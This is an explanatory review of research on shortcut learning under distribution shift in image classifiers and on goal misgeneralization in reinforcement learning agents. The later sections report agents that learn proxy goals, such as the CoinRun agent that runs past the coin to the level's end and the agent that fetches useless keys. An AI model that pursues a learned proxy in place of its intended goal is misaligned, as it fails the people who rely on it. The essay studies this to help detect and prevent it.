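*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Some conditions used images altered by software, for example with added noise or simulated bad weather, and others used new photographs or video frames. Because models with higher ordinary accuracy also tend to do better under a shift, the study measured whether each model did better than its ordinary accuracy would predict. Models that did so on altered images often showed little or no such advantage on natural ones. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, which helped in several cases but left most of the gap between ordinary and shifted accuracy. Noise and fog aren't shortcuts because they don't point to any particular label, so this result bears on shortcut benchmarks only by analogy.

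WILDS, which Koh, Sagawa and colleagues released soon afterwards, is a collection of datasets with natural shifts, such as tissue slides from different hospitals. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2021) reports that the WILDS team first tried IRM and CORAL on seven datasets, and that neither method improved on ERM on any of them. On Camelyon17, where the task is to find tumours in slides from an unfamiliar hospital, both were more than 10 points less accurate than ERM. WILDS later grew to ten datasets, and *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) summarises it as showing that large gaps remain on natural shifts, even for methods that excel on synthetic tasks.

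### Hospital data with and without a planted shortcut

Zhang and colleagues studied both natural and planted shifts in the same medical data. They compared ERM with seven methods designed for several training environments, including IRM, CORAL and a version of group DRO that treats each environment as a group.

In one task, a network used the first 48 hours of an intensive care patient's record to predict whether the patient would die in hospital. The researchers trained it on 18,007 patients from three regions of the United States and tested it on 10,827 from the South. In the other, a network predicted disease from chest X-rays. The training images came from two American collections and the test images from PadChest, a Spanish one. Both tasks are scored by AUROC, the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to one without it.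 Random guessing scores 0.5.

On intensive care patients in the South, ERM scored 0.879, higher than the 0.852 scored by a model trained on southern patients. Because the natural shift did not hurt ERM, Zhang and colleagues draw no conclusion about the methods from this test. The shift did hurt ERM on the X-rays. Across eight diagnoses, it scored 0.862 on the Spanish images, compared with 0.894 for a model trained on them, and the seven other methods scored between 0.794 and 0.857. On pneumonia alone, CORAL scored 0.756 and ERM scored 0.718, but ERM's score varied by 0.053 between runs.

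The researchers then added a shortcut to the intensive care records, much as colour was added to Colored MNIST. They gave each patient a yes-or-no flag that copied the outcome with some errors. In the South, the flag was wrong 90% of the time. The table shows the AUROC there for ERM and for the best of the other seven methods. For the first pair of columns, the researchers chose the final models using patients from the training regions. For the second pair, they used patients from hospitals with no recorded region, where the flag was right half the time.

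| Flag's average accuracy in training | ERM | Best other method | ERM, intermediate validation data | Best other method, intermediate validation data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.305 | 0.400 | 0.678 | 0.733 |
| 70% | 0.694 | 0.726 | 0.697 | 0.757 |
| 50% | 0.865 | 0.872 | 0.865 | 0.868 |

When the flag was uninformative, the methods performed about equally well. When it was right 90% of the time, the best method beat ERM by almost 0.1 but still scored below chance, and far below the 0.879 that ERM reached without the flag. Better validation data improved ERM's score about four times as much as switching to the best method did. Taking the best of seven scores also makes the alternatives look slightly better than they are.

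The other methods also barely improved on ERM when the shortcut was extreme. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues discarded patients until death depended strongly on sex. Among the remaining patients, 80% of men and 5% of women died in the Midwest, compared with 10% of men and 50% of women in the South. When the network was given each patient's sex, ERM scored 0.652 and the best other method 0.657. Without that information, the scores were 0.766 and 0.782. Selection bias of this kind is a more plausible way for a shortcut to arise than a corrupted copy of the outcome.

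### Accuracy on the line

One explanation for these results is that shortcuts matter less in practice than in constructed datasets. The main evidence is that models that score higher in distribution also tend to score higher out of distribution, a pattern called accuracy on the line. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori et al., 2021) found strong correlations of this kind on datasets including variants of ImageNet, satellite images and wildlife photographs.

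Formally, the pattern holds for a set of models f if there are a slope a and a small tolerance ε such that

|Φ⁻¹(in-distribution accuracy of f) − a · Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy of f)| ≤ ε for every f

Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function, stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where a one-point improvement is harder to get. The line rises when a is positive.

A shortcut ought to break this pattern, because a model that relies on it more should gain accuracy in distribution and lose it elsewhere. But the cows and camels show how the line can still rise when models use a harmful shortcut, although researchers have often taken a rising line as a sign that such shortcuts are uncommon in practice. Suppose three classifiers rely on the background to different degrees. The table gives their accuracy, in percent, when the animal and background match, when they conflict, and on three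 mixtures of the two kinds of photograph.

| Reliance on background | Matching photographs | Conflicting photographs | In distribution (5% conflict) | Natural test set (10% conflict) | Balanced test set (50% conflict) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 90 | 80 | 89.5 | 89.0 | 85.0 |
| Medium | 94 | 60 | 92.3 | 90.6 | 77.0 |
| Heavy | 98 | 40 | 95.1 | 92.2 | 69.0 |

The classifier that relies most on the background scores highest on the natural test set, both in and out of distribution. The ranking reverses on the balanced test set. Both tests use the same three classifiers, so the rising line reflects how rarely the object and background conflict in the natural test photographs.

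The threshold is easy to calculate. Each step towards heavier reliance gains 4 points on matching photographs and loses 20 on conflicting ones. If r is the share of conflicts in the test set, heavier reliance lowers accuracy when

20r > 4(1 − r), or r > 1/6

A natural test set can contain twice as many conflicts as the training data and still reward the shortcut.

### When a shift can reveal a shortcut

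Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal reliance on a shortcut in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025). The central idea, stated in an earlier workshop paper from the same group, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (2024), is that outside the training distribution, the shortcut's correlation with the label must either reverse or become weak enough relative to noise. In the cow example, "weak enough" means that more than one photograph in six contains a conflict. When a test set meets the conditions, accuracy on the line disappears.

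The researchers call a test set misspecified if it doesn't meet these conditions. They examined the leading OOD datasets, including image datasets from DomainBed and WILDS, and found that most still showed accuracy on the line. ERM often had the highest OOD accuracy on such datasets, as expected if using every correlation in the training data also improves accuracy on the test data.

Constructed datasets can be designed to meet the conditions. The correlation between the shortcut and the label reverses in Colored MNIST's test environment and disappears in the Waterbirds test set. These datasets, which people criticize as unrealistic, may therefore detect reliance on a shortcut better than the natural datasets meant to replace them.

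Natural data that meets the conditions is scarcer. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues list the few datasets that do, and suggest looking for events, such as a pandemic, that changed real-world correlations without researchers intervening. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an account of the paper from the institute that partly funded it, reports that the team also applied its test to CivilComments and found that shortcuts were a concern there.

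The account also describes a 2019 medical example in which researchers trained a model to recognize a collapsed lung. Many of the X-rays that showed one also showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after making the diagnosis. A model that looked for the tube could miss untreated patients, for whom an automatic diagnosis would be most useful. Testing at a second hospital would not necessarily expose the fault. If doctors there also X-ray many patients after inserting the tube, the tube still predicts the diagnosis, and a model that relies on it still scores well.

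The type of shift matters as well as its strength. *OoD-Bench* (2022) distinguishes shifts that bring new features, such as sketches after training on photographs, from shifts that change how an existing feature relates to the label. It compares methods on two groups of benchmarks, each dominated by one type of shift, and finds that methods that are strong on one group are limited on the other. A method that removes shortcuts may therefore not help when the shift brings new features, as it does in most of DomainBed's datasets.

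### Searching for the photographs where the line reverses

If a few conflicts can hide in a large test set, it should be possible to find them. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, do this with a method called OODSelect. They train hundreds or thousands of models on the same data and record which OOD examples each one gets right. Then they choose a fixed number of examples, S, to solve

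minimize over subsets of size S: correlation between in-distribution accuracy and accuracy on the subset

This problem is too hard to solve exactly, so OODSelect gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 and gradually adjusts them. The researchers measure the final correlation on models they did not use to choose the examples.

One of their datasets, Terra Incognita, contains photographs from automatic wildlife cameras. The models were trained on photographs from three camera locations and tested on those from a fourth. Across all 6,122 test photographs the correlation was 0.89, but across 1,000 that OODSelect picked out it was −0.77. The photographs it picked included infrared shots and partly hidden bobcats. Those it left out, such as one of a bobcat in the centre of the frame in daylight, tended to resemble the training data.

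The next table gives the largest subset for each dataset on which the correlation was about −0.3 or lower.

| Test data | Examples in full test set | Examples in largest reversed subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from a new hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS, photographs from a new collection | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
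| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS, sketches | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

On the chest X-rays, where the task was to determine whether a patient had any finding, the correlation was 0.86 for the full test set and −0.60 for the subset of 55,000.

Several checks count against the possibility that the search found a negative correlation by luck. Random subsets had strongly positive correlations. The reversal persisted in models that had no influence on the selection, even those from different architecture families, though it was weaker there. It also held for rank correlations, which a few extreme models can't distort. Selecting the examples least similar to the training data, as measured by CLIP, did not produce the reversal.

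However, the held-out models were judged on the same examples, so the checks show that the pattern generalizes to new models, but not whether it would recur in new patients or photographs. The checks also don't establish what causes the pattern. If someone labels a cow "camel", a more accurate model is more likely to disagree with the label, so a subset full of wrong labels would show a reversed line without any shortcut. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues looked at the examples that models misclassified most, where wrong labels should be common, and found correlations near zero. Random labelling errors are therefore an unlikely explanation.

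Systematic differences in labelling are harder to exclude. Some large chest X-ray datasets are labelled by rules applied to doctors' reports, others by a neural network or by hand. *On the Limits of Cross-Domain Generalization in Automated X-ray Prediction* (2020) reports poor agreement between datasets in which the same images had been relabelled. It also cites a test in which a diagnostic model's AUROC for "infiltration" fell from 0.73 on images from Maryland to 0.60 on images from Spain, while its AUROC for pneumonia rose from 0.73 to 0.83. Models that learn one hospital's labelling habits better could be less accurate at a hospital with different habits, which would reverse the correlation between accuracy at the two hospitals.

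The evidence that the subsets are coherent is uneven. The same examples tended to reappear in subsets of different sizes, which supports coherence. In the chest X-rays, one category of pleural condition (affecting the lining of the lungs) appeared in 68% of the subset and 61% of the full set, a statistically significant but modest difference. Language and vision models gave inconsistent descriptions of what set the chosen images apart. For VLCS, a collection of everyday photographs, one suggestion was "x-ray or radiographic". Some shortcuts may have no description that a person would recognize, since AI systems can predict a patient's race from a chest X-ray using features that nobody has yet been able to see.

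The size of a reversed subset is also a poor measure of how many examples a shortcut harms. Suppose the natural test set in the cow example has 100 photographs, 10 of which contain a conflict. The line stays reversed as long as conflicts make up more than a sixth of the subset, so OODSelect could keep all 10 and add 49 matching photographs. It would then report a reversed subset covering 59% of the test set, although the background misleads on only 10%. The 77% for chest X-rays could likewise include many images on which the shortcut does no harm.

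The finding did not extend to vision-language models that Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues tested without training them on any of these datasets. Their accuracy on the ordinary test data correlated positively with their accuracy on the selected examples in every case, from 0.62 on VLCS to 1.00 on Camelyon17. The researchers warn against reading this as robustness, since both sets of examples were out of distribution for these models, or both were in distribution if pretraining had included the public datasets. The result does suggest that the difficulty of the selected examples is specific to models trained on the original training data, as it would be if it came from a shortcut in that data or a local labelling habit.

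Some researchers object that a correlation that holds over the whole OOD set isn't spurious. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues reply that the link between occupation and gender is so widespread that it will appear in both training and test data. A recommendation system that uses this link can score well on average and still fail people who don't fit the pattern. The two sides are partly asking different questions, since one is concerned with how many errors a system makes and the other with who is affected by them.

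### Label noise and the wrong line

In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) reversed the usual positive correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy over a whole test set by adding wrong labels to the training data. They first trained networks on Colored MNIST with different amounts of label noise, until the networks fitted every training label. In-distribution and OOD accuracy rose together when there was little noise, but with more noise, the networks that did best in distribution did worst OOD.

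They repeated the experiment with satellite images in which the geographic region predicted the label. They trained more than 400 networks and, for the noisy version, corrupted labels with a probability of 0.5. The line sloped downward for networks that memorized the noisy labels. When training stopped before the network had memorized everything, the line still sloped upward, though less clearly.

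The line also rose without label noise, even though the training data contained a planted shortcut, so we cannot infer from a rising line that shortcuts are absent.

The proposed mechanism is that a network can't fit a wrong label using the features that matter, so it finds some irrelevant feature that singles out the example. Each memorized example adds to the irrelevant features in use. They do little harm on similar data but become a liability when a shift changes them. Sanyal and colleagues prove a version of this for linear classifiers. Suppose a shift leaves the relevant features alone and, on average, pushes the irrelevant ones against the classifier's answer. Then, for an input that the classifier assigned to the positive class before the shift, under certain conditions on its weights and margins,

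probability that the shift changes the answer ≥ 1 − e^(−Γ), with Γ = k · (τγ − C/k)² / (2σ²M²)

Here k is the number of irrelevant features the classifier uses, τ and M are the smallest and largest weights on them, γ is the strength of the average push, σ is the spread of the shift, and C is the classifier's largest margin. With τ = M = σ = 1, γ = 0.2 and C = 10, the bound is 39% at k = 100 and 99.8% at k = 400. More training data can make this worse, because at a fixed rate of labelling errors, a larger dataset contains more wrong labels to memorize.

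*Understanding Domain Generalization* (2024) shows that several methods can learn the stable feature despite noisy labels. However, in experiments on synthetic and real datasets with added noise, it finds no clear evidence that this resistance to label noise leads to better performance in general.

### Shortcuts behind real errors

A different approach is to start from mistakes that models make on ordinary questions and work back to the shortcut. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, did this for vision-language models, which answer questions about images:

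1. They gave GPT-4o 55,911 multiple-choice questions from existing benchmarks and kept the 11,225 it got wrong.
2. GPT-4o judged which of its errors could be due to a spurious correlation and proposed the misleading feature. This left 1,717.
3. People checked these and accepted 194.
4. For each one, an image generator made ten pictures with the misleading feature and ten without it. The researchers kept the case if the feature lowered accuracy by at least 30 percentage points for at least one of three models.

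The result was 124 kinds of shortcut, each with one real image and ten synthetic ones. In one example, a person holds an umbrella in sunshine, and the model answers that the weather is rainy. The most common kinds involved an object that dominates the picture (37%) or objects that usually appear together (33%).

These numbers give a rough lower bound on how often shortcuts cause errors in practice. The 124 confirmed cases are 1.1% of GPT-4o's errors and 0.2% of all questions. The true share is probably higher, because the procedure relied on GPT-4o to identify its own mistakes and the final test was strict. But the procedure does not show that shortcuts caused most of the errors.

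The team tested 15 models, all from 2025 or earlier. On the real images, every model did worse than the 40.7% expected from guessing, and the best, a small Qwen model, scored 35.0%. GPT-4o scored 17.3%, but the real images were ones it had already got wrong. The other models' scores are more informative because they show that those models shared many of GPT-4o's errors. On the synthetic images with the misleading feature, the best score was 50.5%, by o4-mini. The models scored between 68% and 85% on ordinary questions from the same sources. Far more capable models have since replaced these, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

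GPT-4o's accuracy on the real images rose from 16.1% to 41.9% when it was prompted to describe possible spurious features first and then answer without using them.

Fine-tuning helped much more. Yang, Lee and colleagues trained two smaller models on some of the 124 kinds of shortcut and tested them on others. The table shows accuracy in percent on real images with unseen kinds of shortcut, and on ordinary questions.

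| Fine-tuning data | Llama, unseen shortcuts | Llama, ordinary questions | Qwen, unseen shortcuts | Qwen, ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6 | 73.4 | 35.2 | 81.2 |
| Real images with shortcuts | 59.2 | 66.5 | 45.6 | 81.4 |
| Synthetic images with shortcuts | 80.0 | 56.8 | 78.4 | 67.2 |
| Synthetic images plus ordinary questions | 71.2 | 64.7 | 64.8 | 74.5 |

Here the gains from training on constructed examples carried over to real photographs and to shortcuts that were not in the training data. The synthetic images probably worked better than the real ones partly because there were ten times as many of them.

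The models may have learned to avoid the obvious answer rather than to look at the whole scene. In every fine-tuning example with a shortcut, the most striking feature suggests the wrong answer. Learning to avoid that answer would explain why scores rose on the held-out shortcuts, where the obvious answer is also wrong, and fell on ordinary questions, where it is usually right. Yang, Lee and colleagues instead interpret the drop on ordinary questions as a sign that models had relied on shortcuts for part of their normal performance. Mixing in ordinary questions during fine-tuning removed about half of the drop and kept most of the gain, so the models did not learn only to avoid the obvious answer. The test covered only about 25 unseen kinds of shortcut, and the scores after synthetic fine-tuning varied by up to nine points.

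### What a failed transfer can mean

Suppose a new method turned the cow classifier that relies heavily on the background into the one that relies on it only lightly. Its accuracy on conflicting photographs would rise from 40% to 80%, but its accuracy on the natural test set would fall from 92.2% to 89.0%, so the method would appear worse than ERM. When a method does better than ERM on Waterbirds but worse on a natural dataset, the natural dataset may therefore be a poor measure of reliance on shortcuts.

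Pretraining can also make natural tests misleading. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) argues that pretraining on ImageNet gives networks information about the test data, most clearly when the test images resemble those in ImageNet. Training from scratch would avoid this, but datasets such as PACS and VLCS are too small for that.

Faulty tests can't explain all the disappointing results, though. In Zhang and colleagues' planted-flag experiment, the test did reveal the shortcut, since the flag was wrong for 90% of southern patients. When the researchers chose models using the training regions, the best method closed only about a sixth of the gap between ERM with the flag and ERM without it. On Camelyon17, IRM and CORAL scored more than 10 points below ERM, which suggests that they damaged useful features as well. In *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization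 Algorithms*, Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2022) found that such methods fail for different reasons on the two kinds of data. On Colored MNIST, most of them made features look the same across the training environments but not in the test environment. On Camelyon17, making features look the same across hospitals made them less useful at a new one, and success on Colored MNIST would not have shown that a method avoids this problem.

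A misspecified test set can still identify the best classifier for some purposes. If about 10% of a developer's future photographs will contain conflicts, and all errors are equally serious, the classifier that relies heavily on the background is the best of the three. The choice changes if errors on the conflicting photographs are much more serious, as when a diagnostic model misses the untreated patients.

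Average reward is a weak measure of goal misgeneralization for the same reason. If the proxy and the intended goal rarely conflict in the test episodes, a capable agent with the wrong goal could score highest in a comparison of remedies, unless the researchers separately scored the episodes where the two conflict.

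## How reinforcement learning agents acquire the wrong goal

An image benchmark can help prevent goal misgeneralization only if it reproduces its causes. Langosco and colleagues name two necessary conditions for misgeneralization. Training must be varied enough to make the agent competent in new situations, and some proxy goal must correlate with the reward in training but not later. Most realistic tasks meet both conditions, so the outcome depends mainly on inductive bias. They expect agents to learn proxies that are easier than the intended goal, either because the proxy uses simpler features or because the agent achieves it more often.

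### A coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles. It receives a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. Langosco and colleagues trained it for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then moved the coin to random places, and the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level.

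An agent that ignores the coin will still touch it sometimes. When Armstrong and colleagues repeated the experiment, their agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck. Shah and colleagues used a different training algorithm and a network with memory, and averaged over ten random seeds. Their agent earned almost the same reward whether or not the coin was visible.

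When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the CoinRun training levels, the agent went for the coin much more often at test time, and more randomization helped further. If an agent that ignores the coin still touches it 55% of the time, it misses the coin in 45% of those randomized levels and loses only about 0.9% of the total available reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that a proxy can survive when counterexamples are this rare, but in CoinRun it mostly did not.

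Image classifiers have done worse even with a larger share of counterexamples. On Waterbirds, where counterexamples make up 5% of the training images, a classifier trained with empirical risk minimization (ERM) got 40% of the worst group wrong. The comparison is loose because Waterbirds has only 240 counterexamples, which a network can memorize, while 2% of the 100,000 reinforcement learning levels is about 2,000 levels.

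The CoinRun agent also learned two proxies. Its training algorithm, PPO, trains an "actor" to choose actions and a "critic" to estimate how much reward is still to come. Langosco and colleagues ran the critic on 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level, and the coin made no discernible difference. They then changed the end wall so that the agent could pass through it. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the actor went through the wall all 114 times it got there. The actor had apparently learned to move right, while the critic had learned to assign high value to reaching the wall. A prediction that the agent would pursue the end of the level would have been only roughly right about either.

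### Mazes and keys

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the agent still went to the corner. They then trained agents with the cheese placed randomly in a larger region around the corner. Performance improved as the region grew, but the agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. Scattering the cheese near the corner probably worked less well than scattering a few coins across whole levels because the corner remained a good place to look.

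*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examines one of these networks, for which the cheese was always in the top right 5-by-5 region during training. According to the paper, the network pursues several goals and goes to the cheese in some mazes and to the corner in others, so which feature it follows depends on the maze.

In the maze task with the yellow line, the ambiguity was between colour and shape. The agent's 89% preference for a yellow gem over a red line comes from 102 trials and excludes trials in which it had to cross the red line to reach the gem.

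In the keys-and-chests task, the proxy is collecting keys, which is a step toward the reward. The agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth fetching. At test time there were twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. Sometimes it got stuck trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

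Keys don't look like chests and earn no reward by themselves. But they are a step toward the reward, and the agent collects them more often than it would find a reward by chance without them. Langosco and colleagues suggest this as one reason the agent learned to pursue keys.

### Causes other than a misleading cue

An agent can also learn the wrong goal when nothing it sees is misleading. Shah and colleagues put an agent in a 10-by-10 grid with ten trees and gave it a reward of 1 for each tree it chopped down. If n trees are standing and n is less than 10, the chance that a new one appears in a given step is

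r = 0.3 × log(1 + n) / log(11), but never less than 0.000001

The chance that a new tree appears on a given step is about 29% with nine trees standing, 22% with five and 9% with one. With none, a new tree appears about once in a million steps. The agent therefore does best in the long run if it stops chopping when trees are scarce.

The agent learned continuously, with no separate test phase, and could see the whole grid throughout. At first it chopped so poorly that there were nearly always ten trees, and any improvement in its chopping raised its reward. The goals "chop as fast as possible" and "chop sustainably" fitted this experience equally well. Its growing skill then made the two goals diverge. The agent usually cut down every tree, and its reward stayed near zero for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. In runs where no trees could grow back from zero, it never recovered.

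In the earlier experiment with apples and shields, Shah and colleagues fixed the problem by lengthening the training episodes. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps, instead of 25, encountered situations without monsters during training and behaved almost exactly like agents trained on the full 200. The 25-step agent collected too many shields and too few apples, but its behavior fell somewhere between the intended goal and the pure proxy "always prefer shields".

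One example of goal misgeneralization involved no reinforcement learning. Researchers gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples of arithmetic expressions, each with exactly two unknown values that the model had to ask for. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns, but when there were none, it asked redundant questions such as "What's 6?" Every example had contained a question before the answer, and the model reproduced that pattern despite instructions to answer once it knew all the values.

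### Failures that researchers built and failures they found

Researchers built nearly all of these environments to produce the failure. CoinRun is a partial exception, because the standard game also puts the coin at the end of the level, and researchers changed only the test levels. For the mazes and the keys task, they changed the training levels too. A remedy that works on these agents has worked on another constructed test, but not yet on a real case.

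Some failures arose without researchers planning them. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that followed its partner between coloured spheres, a behaviour the researchers say they "didn't design". The agent's developers had included an expert partner so that the agent could learn from others and avoid extensive exploration. However, researchers still had to build the partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order.

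The Atari game Pong also contains a shortcut that no experimenter planted. The computer opponent moves its paddle up and down to follow the ball, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) reports that an agent used the opponent's paddle to estimate where the ball was. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), an agent that easily beat its opponent could not return the ball once the opponent was hidden.

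The latter paper compares this with CoinRun, but an agent that can't return the ball once it loses its cue is no longer competent. Under the definitions used by Langosco and colleagues and by Shah and colleagues, that is closer to a capability failure than to goal misgeneralization. Pong is good evidence that ordinary training environments contain shortcuts, but weaker evidence that they produce competent agents with the wrong goal.

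### One goal after another

Developers of advanced AI systems usually train them in several stages, which raises the question of whether goals learned in an early stage survive a later one. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this with agents in small mazes. Each maze contained a goal object that was black, red or blue and shaped like a cross, diamond, plus or ring. The agent had up to 200 steps to reach the object. It received a reward of 1 for the step that reached it and lost 0.1 for each step that did not.

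The researchers trained 12 agents, one for each combination of colour and shape. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy on a different red or black goal, which gave 96 agents trained in two stages. Each stage lasted three million steps. For later analyses, they added 190 agents. Some of these agents' training mazes also contained a distractor, an object that had no effect on the reward.

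Brown and Young tested the agents' preferences by putting each agent in mazes with two objects and recording which one it reached first. Adding a new colour and two new shapes made 24 possible objects, which gave 276 pairs. Each pair was a test environment, and each agent played 100 episodes in it.

The agents could have behaved erratically, since most of their training said nothing about how to choose between two objects. Brown and Young checked this by giving each object a score V for each agent, using the formula that rates chess players:

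probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

An object that scores 200 points higher than another should be preferred 76% of the time. The researchers fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. Excluding near-ties, the scores identified the preferred object in 89.73% of the held-out pairs. The method would have failed for an agent that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. But an agent can have coherent preferences in this sense without any planning. One that simply reacts more strongly to crosses than to rings would also be easy to predict.

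Brown and Young then averaged the scores of all objects that shared a feature. Three patterns emerged:

- **Early goals persisted.** An agent that trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still had strong preferences for blue objects and for diamonds.
- **Early goals blocked later ones.** After training on a red diamond, an agent that went on to train on a red cross valued red more, but it valued crosses far less than an agent that had trained only on the red cross.
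- **Order mattered when the goals shared a feature.** Swapping the two stages could change the final preferences a great deal. When the goals had nothing in common, Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order.

### Forecasting preferences from training history

Their forecasting method, called latent policy gradients, replaces an agent's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers, w, and simulates how training changes them. Let φ be a list of ones and zeros that records an object's colour and shape, and let S be a matrix that makes some features easier to learn than others. The object's value to the agent is v = φ · Sw, and the predicted chance that the agent reaches it, when it is the only object in the maze, is

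eᵛ / (1 + eᵛ)

Simulated training raises this chance, but a term with weight τ rewards some remaining randomness, so the value levels off at 1/τ. Without distractors, a completed stage of training on goal φ changes the numbers from w₀ to

w = w₀ + [(1/τ − φ · Sw₀) / |Sᵀφ|²] · Sᵀφ

The first factor is how far the goal's current value is from its target. If an earlier stage has given the goal some value, less remains to be learned. When all features are equally easy to learn, the target is 1, and the agent starts from zero, the formula gives each feature the following value.

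| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

In the middle row, training on the red diamond has already given red a value of 0.5. The red cross therefore starts halfway to its target, and red and cross split the other half. Diamond keeps its value because nothing in the second stage lowers it. This calculation reproduces all three patterns. It also resembles a classic theory of animal conditioning, in which an animal learns little about a new signal that appears alongside one it already associates with food.

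With S and two other settings fitted to the behaviour of all 298 agents, the method identified the preferred object in 87.71% of clear cases. On the measure that ignores episodes in which the agent reached neither object, it was right 79.03% of the time. Both percentages come from the same agents used for the fit, so they do not show how accurately the method would predict the preferences of new agents.

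Brown and Young measured how far the predicted probabilities for new agents were from the observed ones using the KL divergence, which is zero for a perfect prediction. The divergence was 0.153 for held-out training histories, almost the same as the 0.151 for histories used in the fit. Guessing that all outcomes were equally likely gave 0.368, and scores fitted directly to each agent's own choices gave 0.092, the best that any such scores could do. The method therefore covered about 78% of the distance between guessing and that best result. In a harder test, the method was fitted only to single-stage agents, and its divergence for two-stage agents was 0.185, compared with 0.378 for guessing.

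Earlier stages clearly mattered, since the method's result fell from 87.71% to 77.28% when it considered only the last stage. But treating the two stages as simultaneous lowered it only to 87.10%. Order can strongly affect particular agents but account for little of the overall variation, and Brown and Young acknowledge that their model may not fully capture the effects of order.

The experiments used one network design, one training algorithm, one kind of maze and at most two stages, with a single random seed for each agent. The method also needs a list of the features that might matter and the observed preferences of many similar agents. Such a list was available here because the designers chose the mazes' colours and shapes, but nobody has one for a general-purpose agent. Forecasting which feature an agent will follow, prediction (b), thus seems possible within a well-studied family of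 agents, but it is still unclear whether results from image classifiers could replace studying that family.

### Colour and shape in classifiers and agents

The best evidence on classifiers comes from *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021). Scimeca, Oh and colleagues trained networks on simple figures on a black background, with colour, shape, size and orientation each predicting the label perfectly. They then tested the networks on figures whose cues conflicted, such as a small blue triangle whose size, colour and shape each indicated a different label.

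A fully connected network, a convolutional one and a vision transformer all followed colour almost every time. The order of preference was much the same across ten random initializations. Without colour as a cue, the networks mainly used size. On photographs of faces, the networks tended to use ethnicity more than gender, and gender more than age, though no cue dominated to the same degree.

Scimeca and colleagues explain this by simplicity. They looked for the smallest network that could memorize the labels for each cue and found that it needed about 1,200 parameters for colour, 4,600 for size and 17,600 for shape. For orientation, even 273,000 were not enough. According to the theory they draw on, the chance that randomly chosen parameters produce a function f has an upper limit that shrinks exponentially with the function's complexity K(f):

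p(f) ≲ 2^(−a·K(f) + b), where a and b are constants and a is positive

Training is then more likely to end at a simple rule, such as one based on colour, because many more parameter settings produce it.

This result would have correctly predicted that the agent of Langosco and colleagues would choose the yellow gem, but the agent may have chosen it for other reasons. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) reports that the game shrinks its images to 64 by 64 pixels before the agent sees them. In a sample of 100 levels, this made the red line vanish about half the time and the gem about a fifth of the time. When the objects were visible, they covered one to four pixels. The agent's preference for the gem is therefore weaker evidence than it appears, because in many trials the agent could not see the line.

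Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a simpler 5-by-5 maze with clearly visible objects in pure colours, and trained more than 1,000 agents. Most of the first 100 still preferred a yellow gem to a red line. When the researchers made the line green, many agents preferred the line while others still chose the gem, even though their training differed only in the random seed.

Their explanation is that the agent receives each image as three separate grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line using either of those two grids. An agent that uses the red grid has trouble seeing a green line and goes to the yellow gem. An agent that uses the green grid can see both objects and apparently goes to the line. If so, the agent chooses by shape when it can see both objects.

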